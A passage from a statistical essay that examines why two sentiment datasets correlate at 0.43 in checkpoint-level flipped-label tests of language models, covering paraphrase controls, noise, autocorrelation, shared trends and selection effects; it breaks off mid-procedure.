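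A correlation of 0.43 therefore doesn't show that the model treats short and long reviews as two different tasks. It may treat them as an easy and a hard version of the same task. The extra sentiment words could even be what makes IMDB harder. Wen and colleagues would then be right about the surface patterns, but the model would still be using a single mechanism.

The score matrix could help decide between these readings. If there is a single mechanism, the bottom-left cell of the table, which counts checkpoints that pass IMDB but fail SST-2, should be nearly empty. If it contains more checkpoints than noise would explain, then something must affect the two datasets separately. Soft scores would also help, because they show how far each checkpoint was from passing. Wen and colleagues have released their code and data, so other researchers can try these checks.

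IMDB might also be harder because its prompts contain fewer examples with flipped labels. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, provides some evidence that the number of examples matters. He tested the finished model LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct with one, two, four and eight flipped examples, scoring it against the true labels. On sentiment, one flipped example lowered accuracy by 5 to 10 points, and eight lowered it by more than 40.

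With eight examples for each dataset, the model gave the flipped label on 52.6% of SST-2 items and 51.6% of IMDB items, so the long IMDB reviews were hardly more difficult than the short SST-2 phrases. This is some evidence against the conjecture and for the number of examples as the explanation.

I wouldn't put much weight on this result. A model that follows the flip about half the time on a two-way choice may be close to guessing, and if it guesses on two datasets, its results on them will look similar whatever their surface patterns. Krishna Kumar also limited prompts to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off some of the long IMDB reviews. And the model had been instruction-tuned (fine-tuned on tasks written as instructions), which made models less likely to follow flipped labels in experiments by Jerry Wei and colleagues. The study doesn't show what happens between 24 and 64 examples in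 a large model without instruction tuning.

Two of the eight datasets, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes, offer a fairer comparison for the conjecture. The phrases in SST-2 come from the same collection of review snippets that makes up Rotten Tomatoes. Both have short texts, the same two labels and 64 examples in the prompt. The main difference is that SST-2 includes fragments such as "style and mystification", while the Rotten Tomatoes items are usually whole sentences.

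If surface patterns explain the low correlation between SST-2 and IMDB, then SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes should correlate much more strongly. Wen and colleagues don't discuss this pair separately, but if their range of 0.4 to 0.6 covers all the sentiment datasets, the correlation can't be much higher than 0.6. That would be surprisingly low for two datasets with the same source, and differences in review length or number of examples couldn't explain it. Perhaps the fragments matter more than expected, or perhaps random error in the scores lowers all of these correlations, including the 0.43.

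Wen and colleagues tested the conjecture differently, by having a language model reword SST-2 and IMDB. Rewording roughly preserves a review's length and most of its sentiment words, and the paraphrased versions of each dataset did correlate strongly.

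## Using paraphrases to test the role of surface patterns

A paraphrase control correlates a dataset with a reworded version of itself. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the correlation between SST-2 and IMDB is only 0.43 because their surface patterns differ. If so, two versions of one dataset with nearly the same patterns should correlate strongly.

The researchers had Claude, Anthropic's language model, write two paraphrased versions of SST-2 and two of IMDB, then compared how the scores on these versions rose and fell over training. They describe mode-hopping as "strongly universal" across paraphrases of the same dataset, but they show the correlations only in a chart.

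The conjecture would have failed this test if SST-2 had correlated with its own paraphrase at only about 0.43. New wording alone would then have been enough to lower the correlation that far, so the length of IMDB reviews would not have been needed to explain it.

The control also bears on memorisation. SST-2 and IMDB are old public datasets, so a model may have seen the reviews and their labels in training. A checkpoint that recalls a review's original label will tend to fail the flipped-label test on it, but it has no such memory of a paraphrase that Claude has just written. If this kind of recall came and went during training, scores on the original reviews would swing much more than scores on the paraphrases, and the two would correlate weakly. (This argument needs a comparison with the original reviews. Two paraphrases could correlate strongly with each other even if the model had memorised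 the originals.)

### What a paraphrase keeps the same

The difficulty with the control is that a paraphrase keeps much more than the surface patterns. It also keeps the concept, the content of each review, roughly its length, and probably its difficulty. The prompt presumably keeps its labels and its number of examples too. Several explanations for the 0.43 therefore lead to the same prediction:

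| Why SST-2 and IMDB might correlate at only 0.43 | Predicted correlation between a dataset and its paraphrase |
|---|---|
| IMDB reviews contain more sentiment words | Strong |
| IMDB is a harder version of the same task | Strong |
| IMDB prompts have 24 examples, SST-2 prompts 64 | Strong |
| The model uses separate mechanisms for short and long texts | Strong |
| The model remembers some of the original reviews and their labels | Weak |
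| Scores depend heavily on which reviews and examples the test happens to use | Weak if each version uses new ones, strong if all versions use the same ones |

The strong correlations that Wen and colleagues found are evidence against memorised reviews as the explanation, but they barely help us decide whether the explanation is sentiment words, difficulty, the number of examples or length.

Paraphrases don't rule out random error either. The natural way to make a paraphrased dataset is to reword the same 1,000 reviews and examples. If the original examples happen to suit a checkpoint, the reworded ones probably will too, so both scores go up. A stricter control would use different reviews and examples for each version.

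A short calculation shows how much the effect of surface patterns would have to vary between checkpoints. Suppose scores on SST-2 and IMDB both have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across checkpoints and correlate at $r$. The gap between a checkpoint's two scores then has a standard deviation of

$$\sigma_{\text{gap}} = \sigma\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

If $\sigma$ is 20 points, a correlation of 0.43 means that the gap has a standard deviation of about 21 points, so it varies about as much as the scores do. With a correlation of 0.95, it would be about 6 points. The extra sentiment words in IMDB could explain the larger spread only if they lowered some checkpoints' scores a great deal and others' hardly at all. That is possible, because these words will lower the score of a checkpoint that relies on single words more than that of one that judges the whole review. But the paraphrase control doesn't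 test this, since paraphrasing hardly changes the number of sentiment words.

### Rewording benchmark questions

Other researchers have reworded benchmark questions to see how much a model's score depends on the original wording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), the largest of these experiments, tested 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, while the answer options and their order stayed the same.

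Paraphrasing the questions hardly changed the models' rankings. On every benchmark, the Kendall correlation between the rankings on the original and paraphrased questions was above 0.9, so fewer than 5% of pairs of models changed places. But most models scored lower on the paraphrases. On MMLU, a large test of academic and professional knowledge, 28 of the 34 models did worse, five stayed about the same and one did better.

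These two findings are compatible. Kendall's coefficient measures only the order of the scores, which stays the same if rewording lowers every score by about the same amount. There is some evidence that rewording affects models in similar ways. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) rewrote mathematics and knowledge questions in many styles and found that the kinds of rewriting that reduced accuracy most were largely the same across eight models.

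The wide range of model accuracy also helps keep the ranking stable. In the experiment by Lunardi and colleagues, average accuracy ran from 24% to 87%, so losing a few points can't move a model far in the ranking. Checkpoints of one model score much closer together on an ordinary benchmark, and the same rewording could reorder them. The correlation should again be high on the flipped-label test, where scores vary widely.

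The count of 28 models shows how common the drops in score are, but not how large. Lunardi and colleagues assembled 1,000 versions of each test, randomly choosing one of the six wordings for each question, and counted a model as worse if its original score was above the middle half of its scores on those versions. Each version of MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so a model's scores will be very close together, and a loss of well under one percentage point can be enough to count it as worse.

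Part of the fall may come from memorised wording. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, also found that two models with about 7 billion parameters were less accurate on paraphrased science questions, and considers this consistent with the models having seen the originals. Lunardi and colleagues looked for signs of this by comparing benchmarks of different ages. More models tended to get worse on older benchmarks, but the correlation was weak (−0.33), not statistically significant, and based on six benchmarks. Faulty paraphrases could also lower the scores, and Lunardi and colleagues still plan to check theirs by hand.

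### Stable scores and unstable answers

Individual answers can change a lot even when the ranking of models stays stable. In the Lunardi experiment, the rankings barely moved, but 15% to 30% of the questions, averaged over the models, received at least two different answers across their six wordings.

This is because a dataset score averages over many questions. Suppose rewording a review randomly raises or lowers a checkpoint's chance of labeling it correctly by 30 percentage points. Over 1,000 reviews, these changes mostly cancel, and the average moves by about one point (30 divided by the square root of 1,000). If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across checkpoints, random shifts of one point leave the correlation above 0.99.

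A paraphrase control with 1,000 reviews can give a nearly perfect correlation even if the model's answers depend heavily on the wording of each review. An effect will lower the correlation much only if it pushes the answers to many reviews in the same direction, and does so more at some checkpoints than at others. Testing whether a checkpoint treats a review and its paraphrase alike requires comparing its answers review by review.

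Agreement between those answers is also ambiguous. In Lunardi and colleagues' study, more consistent models tended to be less accurate among those with up to 15 billion parameters (a correlation of −0.51) and more accurate among larger ones (0.79). A model that always picks the same option is perfectly consistent. Similarly, a checkpoint that always gives the usual label for the sentiment will answer both versions of a review alike and get both wrong.

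Thakur and colleagues report larger differences between wordings. They used about 20 rewritten versions of each problem and removed those that a second language model judged to have a different answer. Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, 38.2% in every wording, and 99.2% in at least one.

The first of these extremes is less alarming than it looks, because a model that independently failed each rewording 5% of the time would get all 20 versions right on only 36% of problems. Many of the changes also go well beyond paraphrase. Some address the reader as a chef or a detective, and others add questions to the problem.

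They also found that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while the weakest tend to gain. This is partly because a model that already solves 93% of the problems can gain at most 7 points but can lose up to 93.

Their result on length matters more for comparing SST-2 with IMDB. Models lost the fewest correct answers when the paraphrase was about as long as the original. Length may therefore affect answers even when the meaning stays the same, which is a reason to record the length of each paraphrase. An SST-2 item such as "well-made entertainment" is hard to reword without adding words, so a paraphrased SST-2 may be noticeably longer than the original.

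### Rewording the instruction

Rewording the instruction can have a much larger effect than rewording the questions. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, showed this for an earlier generation of models. They collected around 200 equivalent instructions for each of 25 tasks and ran up to 16 models with each instruction.

They measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if every instruction ranks the models identically and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. With this many instructions, $W$ is practically equal to the average Spearman correlation between pairs of rankings. $W$ was between 0.27 and 0.54 on ten simple language tasks, such as writing a word without a given letter, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on 15 harder reasoning tasks.

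Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. Opposite changes like these alter how models rank against each other.

For 15 of the 25 tasks, Mizrahi and colleagues found a pair of instructions whose rankings mostly disagreed (a negative Kendall correlation). A few such pairs could arise by chance, because 240 instructions give nearly 29,000 pairs to search and each accuracy came from only 100 test items. The values of $W$ are more convincing because they take all the instructions into account.

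The wording of the instruction has more influence than the wording of any single question because the instruction appears in every prompt. A model that misreads it may answer every question incorrectly, and adding more questions won't average the error away.

The flipped-label test uses a fixed template rather than a conventional instruction. In Wen and colleagues' prompts, the word "Review" comes before each text in the three film datasets, "Verse" before each line of poetry and "Question" before each Yahoo item. Paraphrasing the reviews doesn't change this template, so a useful second control would keep the SST-2 reviews and change the template, for instance by replacing "Review" with "Text", or the labels Positive and Negative with Good and Bad. If scores under two templates correlated at only about 0.43, an incidental feature of the prompt would matter as much as the change from SST-2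 to IMDB, and sentiment words would be only one of many possible explanations.

Newer models may be less sensitive to the wording of instructions. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, provide some indirect evidence from a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). They gave Llama3-8B-Instruct 1,920 short stories and asked about either the topic or the emotion of each one. They then fitted mathematical maps from the activations under the topic question to those under the emotion question.

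Maps fitted with a reworded emotion question predicted the activations under the original question almost as well as maps fitted with the original question, except in the earliest layers. Maps fitted on one set of texts transferred only partly to another. Transfer was worse from the emotional stories to the passages in various writing styles than from those passages to the stories.

Wen and colleagues found a similar contrast, with rewording changing little and a new dataset changing more. But Cheng and Kriegeskorte studied the activations of finished models rather than failures across checkpoints, and they reworded the question put to the model rather than the texts. Similar activations can also lead to different answers. And their two sets of texts differ in several ways at once, as SST-2 and IMDB do, so we can't tell which difference made the transfer only partial.

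### A design that separates length from sentiment words

A better test would keep the concept, the labels and the source of the reviews fixed while changing one surface property at a time. The experiment described below is only a proposal.

The simplest version would shorten IMDB reviews to the length of SST-2 phrases and check whether the correlation with SST-2 rises. Keeping only the first few words of each review won't work. One IMDB review in Wen and colleagues' prompts begins "I am guessing the reason this movie did so well at". Its flipped label is Positive, so the review is negative, but nobody could tell that from the opening. Someone would have to choose or write a short passage that contains the verdict.

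Even then, cutting a review changes its length and its number of sentiment words together. A two-by-two design separates them. Each review gets four versions, here with invented lengths:

| | Few sentiment words (1 in 40) | Many sentiment words (4 in 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Short (40 words) | 1 sentiment word | 4 sentiment words |
| Long (160 words) | 4 sentiment words | 16 sentiment words |

The short version with many sentiment words could use phrases such as "hugely enjoyable". The short version with few could express most of the verdict through statements like "I watched it twice in one weekend", which show approval without the usual words. Adding 120 words of neutral plot summary to the short version with four sentiment words produces the long version with four, while adding 120 words of further opinion produces the long version with 16.

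Two of the versions then contain the same four sentiment words, but one is four times as long as the other. This matters because Wen and colleagues' conjecture is about the number of sentiment words, which rises with length in ordinary reviews.

Scoring every checkpoint on all four versions with flipped labels gives four columns and six correlations. The rival explanations make different predictions about them:

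| Explanation | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|
| The number of sentiment words matters | The two versions with four sentiment words correlate most strongly, despite their different lengths |
| The proportion of sentiment words matters | Versions with the same proportion correlate strongly, whatever their length |
| Length matters in itself | Versions of the same length correlate strongly, whatever their sentiment words |
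| One mechanism handles all four, but some are harder | Versions with similar pass rates correlate most strongly, and checkpoints that pass a harder version also pass the easier ones |
| The cause is something the design keeps fixed, such as the number of examples | All six correlations are strong |

Real results may well be a mixture, since the number of sentiment words could itself be what makes a version harder.

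If the prompt pairs long test reviews with long examples and short ones with short examples, a low correlation could come from either the examples or the test reviews. The best first run would use the same 24 examples, drawn evenly from the four versions, for every test review. A second run could match the examples to the test reviews, as Wen and colleagues' prompts do. Comparing the two runs would show whether long reviews cause problems mainly as examples or as the text to be labeled.

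The rewritten reviews also need checking, because automatic rewording makes mistakes. Mizrahi and colleagues checked their machine-written instructions by hand and rejected 10% for the simple language tasks and about 16% for the reasoning tasks. Reviews with few sentiment words are probably at greater risk, since removing the obvious words can remove the verdict too. People who haven't seen the original should read a sample of each version and say whether the writer liked the film.

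Each version should also be tested with ordinary labels. If checkpoints do well on three versions and badly on the fourth, the rewriting has probably made that version's sentiment unclear, and its flipped-label scores will be hard to interpret.

If all six correlations are strong, the next step is to run the original SST-2 with 24 examples, the same number as IMDB. If the correlation between SST-2 and IMDB stays near 0.43, the remaining possible explanations are differences that the design leaves out, such as the sentence fragments in SST-2 or IMDB reviews much longer than 160 words.

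## How noise, small samples and selection distort the correlation

A measured correlation can differ from the true one for reasons unrelated to how a model judges sentiment. Noise and a restricted range of scores lower it, shared trends and selective reporting usually raise it, and a small number of checkpoints can raise or lower it.

### Noise in the scores

A checkpoint tested on 232 lines of verse would get a slightly different score on another 232 lines. Errors like this make two columns look less related than they are, because the errors in one column are unrelated to those in the other. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the size of the effect in 1904:

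$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_A R_B}$$

$R_A$ and $R_B$ are the reliabilities of the two columns. Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects real differences between checkpoints.

Suppose the real accuracies on Poem Sentiment and IMDB are near 50% and have a standard deviation of 5 points across checkpoints. The sampling error of an accuracy $p$ on $n$ items has variance $p(1-p)/n$, so its standard deviation is 3.3 points for the 232 items of Poem Sentiment and 1.6 points for the 1,000 items of IMDB. The reliabilities are then 25/(25 + 10.8) = 0.70 and 25/(25 + 2.5) = 0.91. Even if the real accuracies were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would be about 0.80.

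Sampling noise lowers the correlation much less when scores vary widely. With a true standard deviation of 20 points, the reliabilities are 0.97 and 0.99, and a perfect correlation would be measured as 0.98. So if flipped-label scores vary as much as the mode-hopping curves suggest, a shortage of test items can't explain why SST-2 and IMDB correlate at only 0.43.

The choice of examples in the prompt is another source of noise. For noise alone to reduce a perfect correlation to 0.43, the reliabilities would have to be about 0.43. If the measured scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 15 points and the real differences about 13, since variances add and standard deviations don't. Wen and colleagues average each score over four draws of examples, so a single draw would need an error of about 30 points. The same checkpoint would then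 often pass with one set of examples and fail with another. Their plots include shaded bands for the variance between draws, so anyone with the data can check whether it is that large.

The binomial calculation above overstates the noise from the test items, because it assumes that each checkpoint gets its own random sample. In practice, every checkpoint answers the same questions. If the sample is easy, all the scores go up together, which doesn't change the correlation. For two checkpoints that both score about 50% on 232 items, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 4.6 points if the samples are separate. If the items are the same and the checkpoints differ in correctness on only 10% of them, the standard error falls to 2.1 points.

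It is better to measure reliability directly. The usual method is to split the items into two random halves, score every checkpoint on each half and correlate the two columns. Half a test is less reliable than a whole one, so the result $h$ needs a correction:

$$R = \frac{2h}{1+h}$$

A correlation of 0.54 between the two halves of the benchmark gives a reliability of 0.70 for the whole. If there are four draws of examples, two draws should go with one half of the items and two with the other. If both halves used the same draws, a checkpoint's luck with its examples would look like a real difference between checkpoints.

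Dividing an observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_A R_B}$, where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the reliabilities of the two benchmarks, estimates the true correlation. With reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.91, an observed 0.43 becomes 0.54. The correction also magnifies any other error in the estimate, and it can produce values above 1 when the reliabilities are too low. Reporting both the observed and corrected correlations is safest.

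Repeating the whole measurement is a stricter check than splitting the items. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings of models with those from HELM, an earlier large-scale benchmark study. The average Spearman correlation was 0.74 on ten benchmarks and only 0.25 on four others, where differences in answer format had distorted the scoring. They excluded those four. The 0.74 is encouraging, but the two studies had only three models in common. With three models and no ties, a Spearman correlation can take just four values (−1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1), so this is a rough check on the ranking of all 53 models.

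### Noise between checkpoints

*Signal and Noise* defines noise differently, as how much a model's score varies over the last checkpoints of a training run. For models with a billion parameters, accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged over 1.7 points in the final 30 checkpoints. The paper defines signal as the gap between the best and worst scores in a set of models. The ratio of signal to noise, each divided by the mean score, predicted how often small models would rank training datasets in the same order as large ones (a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks). Neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well.

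One way to reduce noise in that study was to average a model's scores over several neighbouring checkpoints, which raised the agreement between small and large models from 68.9% to 71.3% of pairs on an average of 30 tasks. But this method is wrong for studying mode-hopping because it hides the hops. Averaging OLMo3-32B's scores from before, during and after its collapse to 0% on the "answer+1" test would give an unremarkable 54%. A developer choosing training data can treat that collapse as noise, but here it is the behaviour under study. Averaging over test items and draws of examples instead reduces the error without removing the hops.

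A continuous score is a more suitable remedy. Replacing the usual metric with bits-per-byte raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of programming tasks. The soft score may bring a similar gain on the flipped-label test.

Adding items doesn't always help either, because faulty questions do little to make a test more reliable. *Signal and Noise* reports that 16 MMLU subjects, chosen for their high signal-to-noise ratios, together had a higher ratio than the full test. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of questions contained errors, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

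### Too few checkpoints

Even with perfectly reliable scores, a correlation from a few dozen checkpoints is only a rough estimate. The standard way to calculate its uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which *Assessing time series correlation significance* sets out:

$$z = \operatorname{arctanh}(r), \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from $z$ and converting back to $r$ gives a 95% interval. For $r = 0.43$, $z$ is 0.46. With 40 independent checkpoints, roughly the number available for Apertus, the standard error is 0.164 and the interval runs from 0.14 to 0.65. With 200 checkpoints, it runs from 0.31 to 0.54. With five, the number in the public fine-tuning run of OLMo3-32B, it runs from −0.73 to 0.95, which gives practically no information about the correlation.

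The same uncertainty applies to low correlations. An observed correlation of 0.1 between a sentiment dataset and a topic dataset has an interval of −0.22 to 0.40 with 40 checkpoints, so a single pair couldn't rule out a moderate relationship. With 200 checkpoints the upper end falls to 0.24, well below the correlations between sentiment datasets.

Tables of finished models are often short too. In *Benchmark²*, Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026) average each benchmark's Kendall correlations with the others in its domain. The average is 0.79 for the science test ARC and 0.65 for the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. But the study has only 11 models, or 55 pairs, so the difference amounts to about four pairs of models ordered differently.

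Reducing noise doesn't make up for a lack of rows. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) correlates how linearly a model represents each of 17 kinds of fact with how well it generalises that kind of fact after fine-tuning. For Granite-4.2-3B, three separate fine-tuning runs gave correlations of 0.85, 0.85 and 0.78, with 95% intervals of ±0.21 to ±0.26. Averaging the three runs gave 0.86, but the interval was still ±0.21 because there were only 17 rows.

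### Neighbouring checkpoints are not independent

Fisher's formula assumes that each row is an independent observation. But a checkpoint starts from the parameters of the one before it, so if one does well, the next often will too. The lag-one autocorrelation, which is the correlation of a column with itself moved down by one row, measures this dependence.

Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, review corrections for the problem. The oldest, which the statistician M. S. Bartlett published in 1935, replaces the number of rows $n$ with an effective number:

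$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,\frac{1-a_A a_B}{1+a_A a_B}$$

where $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the lag-one autocorrelations of the two columns. If both are 0.6, their product is 0.36, and 200 checkpoints count as about 94. Forty count as about 19.

| Checkpoints | 95% interval for 0.43 if independent | With autocorrelation of 0.6 in both columns |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.14 to 0.65 | −0.03 to 0.74 |
| 200 | 0.31 to 0.54 | 0.25 to 0.58 |

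With 40 autocorrelated checkpoints, a correlation of 0.43 is compatible with no relationship at all.

Afyouni and colleagues show that ignoring autocorrelation can produce many false correlations. They correlated recorded activity in one region of a person's brain with activity in 114 regions of another person's brain. The two brains were unconnected, so about six of the correlations should have been significant at the 5% level by chance. Instead, 40 were significant under the ordinary test, and three remained so after a correction for autocorrelation.

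The effective sample size depends on the product of the two autocorrelations, so it hardly falls if only one column changes slowly. It may not fall much for mode-hopping either, because a score that collapses and recovers within three checkpoints has little autocorrelation over that stretch. Autocorrelation is high if the model stays in one mode for ten checkpoints. It also depends on the spacing between checkpoints, so one should measure it in each column before applying the correction.

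Keeping only every second checkpoint isn't a good solution, because it reduces the effective sample size. If autocorrelation decays geometrically, a value of 0.6 between neighbouring checkpoints becomes 0.36 between those two steps apart. The remaining 100 checkpoints are then equivalent to 77 independent ones, compared with 94 for the full set.

Bartlett's formula assumes that each score depends on the past only through the score just before it, and that the true correlation between the columns is zero. It is therefore better for testing whether a correlation exists than for putting an interval around 0.43, and the right-hand column of the table is only approximate. Afyouni and colleagues propose a more general correction that also accounts for the relationship between the two series, including at different lags. It still assumes that the statistical behaviour of the series stays the same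 over time, which is a problem for scores that rise during training.

### Shared trends

Two scores that both rise with training will correlate even if nothing else connects them. Suppose each score is a steady rise of $D$ points over the run plus fluctuations with a standard deviation of $s$, and the fluctuations on the two datasets are unrelated. A straight rise has a variance of $D^2/12$, so the correlation is

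$$r = \frac{D^2/12}{D^2/12 + s^2}$$

If scores rise from 40% to 80% with fluctuations of 11.5 points, the shared trend produces a correlation of 0.50. With fluctuations of 20 points, the correlation falls to 0.25. A shared trend is therefore most misleading when scores are otherwise stable, as they are on ordinary benchmarks.

The correlations between the sentiment and topic datasets are near zero, so a trend common to all the flipped-label datasets probably has little effect on the correlations. A trend limited to the sentiment datasets could still inflate the correlations among them.

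One remedy is detrending. Fit a line or smooth curve to each column, with the number of training tokens on the horizontal axis, and correlate what is left over. The curve must not be too flexible. If it bends to follow a collapse that lasts for ten checkpoints, it removes the very failures that the correlation is supposed to compare. For Apertus, whose data mixture changes during training, a separate line for each mixture would be more sensible than one line for the whole run. (Boglioni and colleagues remove a shared rise by another route, regressing out the model's score on the task it was fine-tuned for.)

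The other remedy is differencing, which replaces each score with its change since the previous checkpoint. A steady rise becomes a constant, which does not affect the correlation. The correlation then measures something narrower that is well suited to studying mode-hopping, namely whether the score on IMDB falls at the same time as a sudden fall in the score on SST-2.

Differencing makes noisy scores less reliable, because each change contains the errors of two scores while slow real differences cancel out. Suppose the real scores in the earlier example, which have a standard deviation of 5 points, have a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.6. Differencing then lowers the reliability from 0.70 to 0.48 for the dataset with 232 items, and from 0.91 to 0.80 for the one with 1,000. Even if the real changes agreed perfectly, the expected correlation would be only 0.62. Differencing also counts a fall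 on IMDB one checkpoint after the fall on SST-2 as a disagreement, although the two may have the same cause.

### Floors and ceilings

Scores near the minimum or maximum vary little, which leaves little to correlate. In one of Wen and colleagues' tests, a model counts letters in a word after seeing examples that all have the same answer. OLMo3-7B stays near 0% on this test throughout pre-training. It also gives the intuitive wrong answer nearly every time on two of the three trick arithmetic puzzles. Every pair of puzzles includes at least one of those two, so the model's average correlation on the puzzles comes only from pairs in which at least one puzzle's results barely vary.

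There is a standard formula for the effect of a narrower range. Suppose two columns have a linear relationship with even scatter, and someone keeps only the rows within a narrow band of scores on one of them. If this reduces the standard deviation of that column to a fraction $u$ of its former value, the correlation changes to

$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

If the standard deviation of the scores falls from 20 points to 5, a correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.18. A floor effect has a similar result to leaving out rows, although the failing checkpoints stay in the table with nearly identical scores.

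This matters for the finding that correlations between datasets are higher in larger models, which Wen and colleagues take as a positive sign that generalisation becomes more universal with size. But a larger model with the same underlying relationship between datasets would also show higher correlations, because its scores move away from the floor. One way to separate the two explanations is to recompute the correlation on a set of OLMo3-32B checkpoints whose scores vary as little as those of the 7-billion-parameter model. If the gap between the models disappears, the difference in range caused most of it.

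Soft scores can also help with a floor, because they still distinguish between checkpoints that all fail. If even the probabilities have no real differences, the only remedy is an easier version of the task.

Noise can dominate a correlation even in the middle of the accuracy scale if the model is guessing. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-30B to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested it on seven other datasets where chance accuracy is 50%. The checkpoint that did best on the training task scored within three points of chance on three of the seven. At least one of those three is in 15 of the 21 possible pairs. If the other checkpoints were also close to guessing on them, most of the correlations would mainly reflect noise, and whether they were positive or negative would mean little.

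Researchers can screen out such columns in advance. Desai and colleagues excluded four benchmarks on which the best model beat the median model by less than 0.05 on a normalised scale. Qian and colleagues calculate a "discriminability score" by dividing the standard deviation by the mean, and they interpret the low score of MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, as a possible sign of a ceiling effect. But a correlation doesn't depend on the mean, so it makes more sense to compare the spread with the noise. Models score from 49% to 87% on MATH-500, a wider range than the 9% to 40% on the knowledge test SuperGPQA, yet SuperGPQA's discriminability score is twice as high because its mean is low.

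### Picking the highest correlation

Anyone who calculates many correlations and reports the highest will usually report one that is too high. For $k$ independent correlations with true values of zero, the highest will typically be around

$$r_{\max} \approx \tanh\left(\frac{m_k}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For the 28 pairs of flipped-label datasets, $m_{28}$ is about 2.0. With 40 independent checkpoints, the best of 28 meaningless correlations would be about 0.32. With 200, it would be 0.14. (Pairs that share a dataset aren't fully independent, so these figures are approximate.)

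Wen and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested whether measurements of a model's internal activity could predict which checkpoints generalise well. They took each measurement at every layer of the model, correlated it with the probability of the correct answer and kept the layer with the strongest correlation. Averaged over 14 datasets, these correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.56, but a random baseline reached about 0.4 under the same selection. At least some of the measurements did no better than random numbers, and the best of them beat the baseline by about 0.16.

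Running a random baseline through the same selection is a good remedy because it works even when the candidates are related, as neighbouring layers are. Another remedy is to choose the layer on one part of the training run and calculate its correlation on another. The two parts should be separate stretches of training, because if they alternate checkpoint by checkpoint, each checkpoint in one part has near-copies in the other.

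Selection can also exaggerate how low a correlation is. Wen and colleagues discuss the correlation of 0.43 between SST-2 and IMDB because it seems low for two sentiment datasets. It is near the bottom of a range of 0.4 to 0.6, and even with 200 independent checkpoints, its 95% interval covers most of that range. The pair may need no special explanation, and a repeat of the experiment could well put its correlation in the middle of the range.

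A low p-value is weaker evidence when the data used to test a hypothesis also suggested it. Desai and colleagues tested whether BBQ-accuracy, a social bias benchmark, correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, an idea that came from earlier research on different data. They also tested whether DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, correlates more strongly with knowledge benchmarks, an idea that came from their own correlation matrix. Both tests gave low p-values (below 0.001 and 0.002), but the second result is less convincing because they could have picked it from many possible tests. The analysis has 48 benchmarks and ten alternative concepts for each, which makes 480 possible tests. If every benchmark fitted its own concept and the alternatives equally well, about one test would give a p-value of 0.002 or less by chance.

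### Averages over many pairs

Averaging over pairs of datasets avoids singling out one pair. It also evens out noise that affects only one pair, but it doesn't remove errors that all pairs share. Every pair in the flipped-label test uses the same checkpoints, so if those checkpoints are unrepresentative, all 28 correlations are off. The 28 pairs also come from only eight columns, so one noisy column lowers seven correlations.

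It helps to report the spread of the correlations along with their average, because strong positive and strong negative correlations can average to zero, which looks the same as no relationship anywhere. In Qian and colleagues' table, MATH-500 has an average Kendall correlation of 0.70 with the other mathematics benchmarks, with a standard deviation of 0.18. ARC has an average of 0.79 and a standard deviation of only 0.03, so the average is a good summary of ARC's correlations but a rather poor one of MATH-500's.

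### Permutation tests

A permutation test estimates how often a correlation as strong as the observed one would arise if the columns were unrelated. One shuffles the scores in one column, recalculates the correlation and repeats this many times. Yuan and Shou (2024), in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*, give the p-value as

$$p = \frac{N_{\ge}+1}{N+1}$$

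where $N$ is the number of shuffles and $N_{\ge}$ is the number that gave a correlation at least as strong as the real one. If 20 of 999 shuffles do so, $p$ is 0.021. The test works with any coefficient and doesn't assume that the scores follow a normal distribution.

A permutation test assumes that the rows are interchangeable, but checkpoints from one training run are not, because each checkpoint's scores depend on those of earlier ones. Shuffling destroys this autocorrelation, so the shuffled columns correlate more weakly than two unrelated training curves would. This makes the real correlation look like stronger evidence of a relationship than it is.

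Repeated training runs solve this problem. PolyPythias, van der Wal and colleagues' collection, has ten runs at each model size, with checkpoints at the same steps. Correlating dataset A with dataset B within each run gives ten correlations, and correlating A in one run with B in a different run gives 90. The between-run correlations include any effect of the shared training schedule, such as a steady rise in both scores. If the within-run correlations are clearly higher, something specific to each run must affect both datasets. This comparison accounts for both trends and autocorrelation. Unfortunately, the models are probably too small for the flipped-label test, and all of them performed at chance even on four of the eight ordinary benchmarks.

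For a single run, Yuan and Shou propose sliding one column past the other instead of shuffling it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Remove $r$ checkpoints from each end of column A.
2. Correlate what remains with every stretch of column B of the same length, from $r$ places earlier to $r$ places later.
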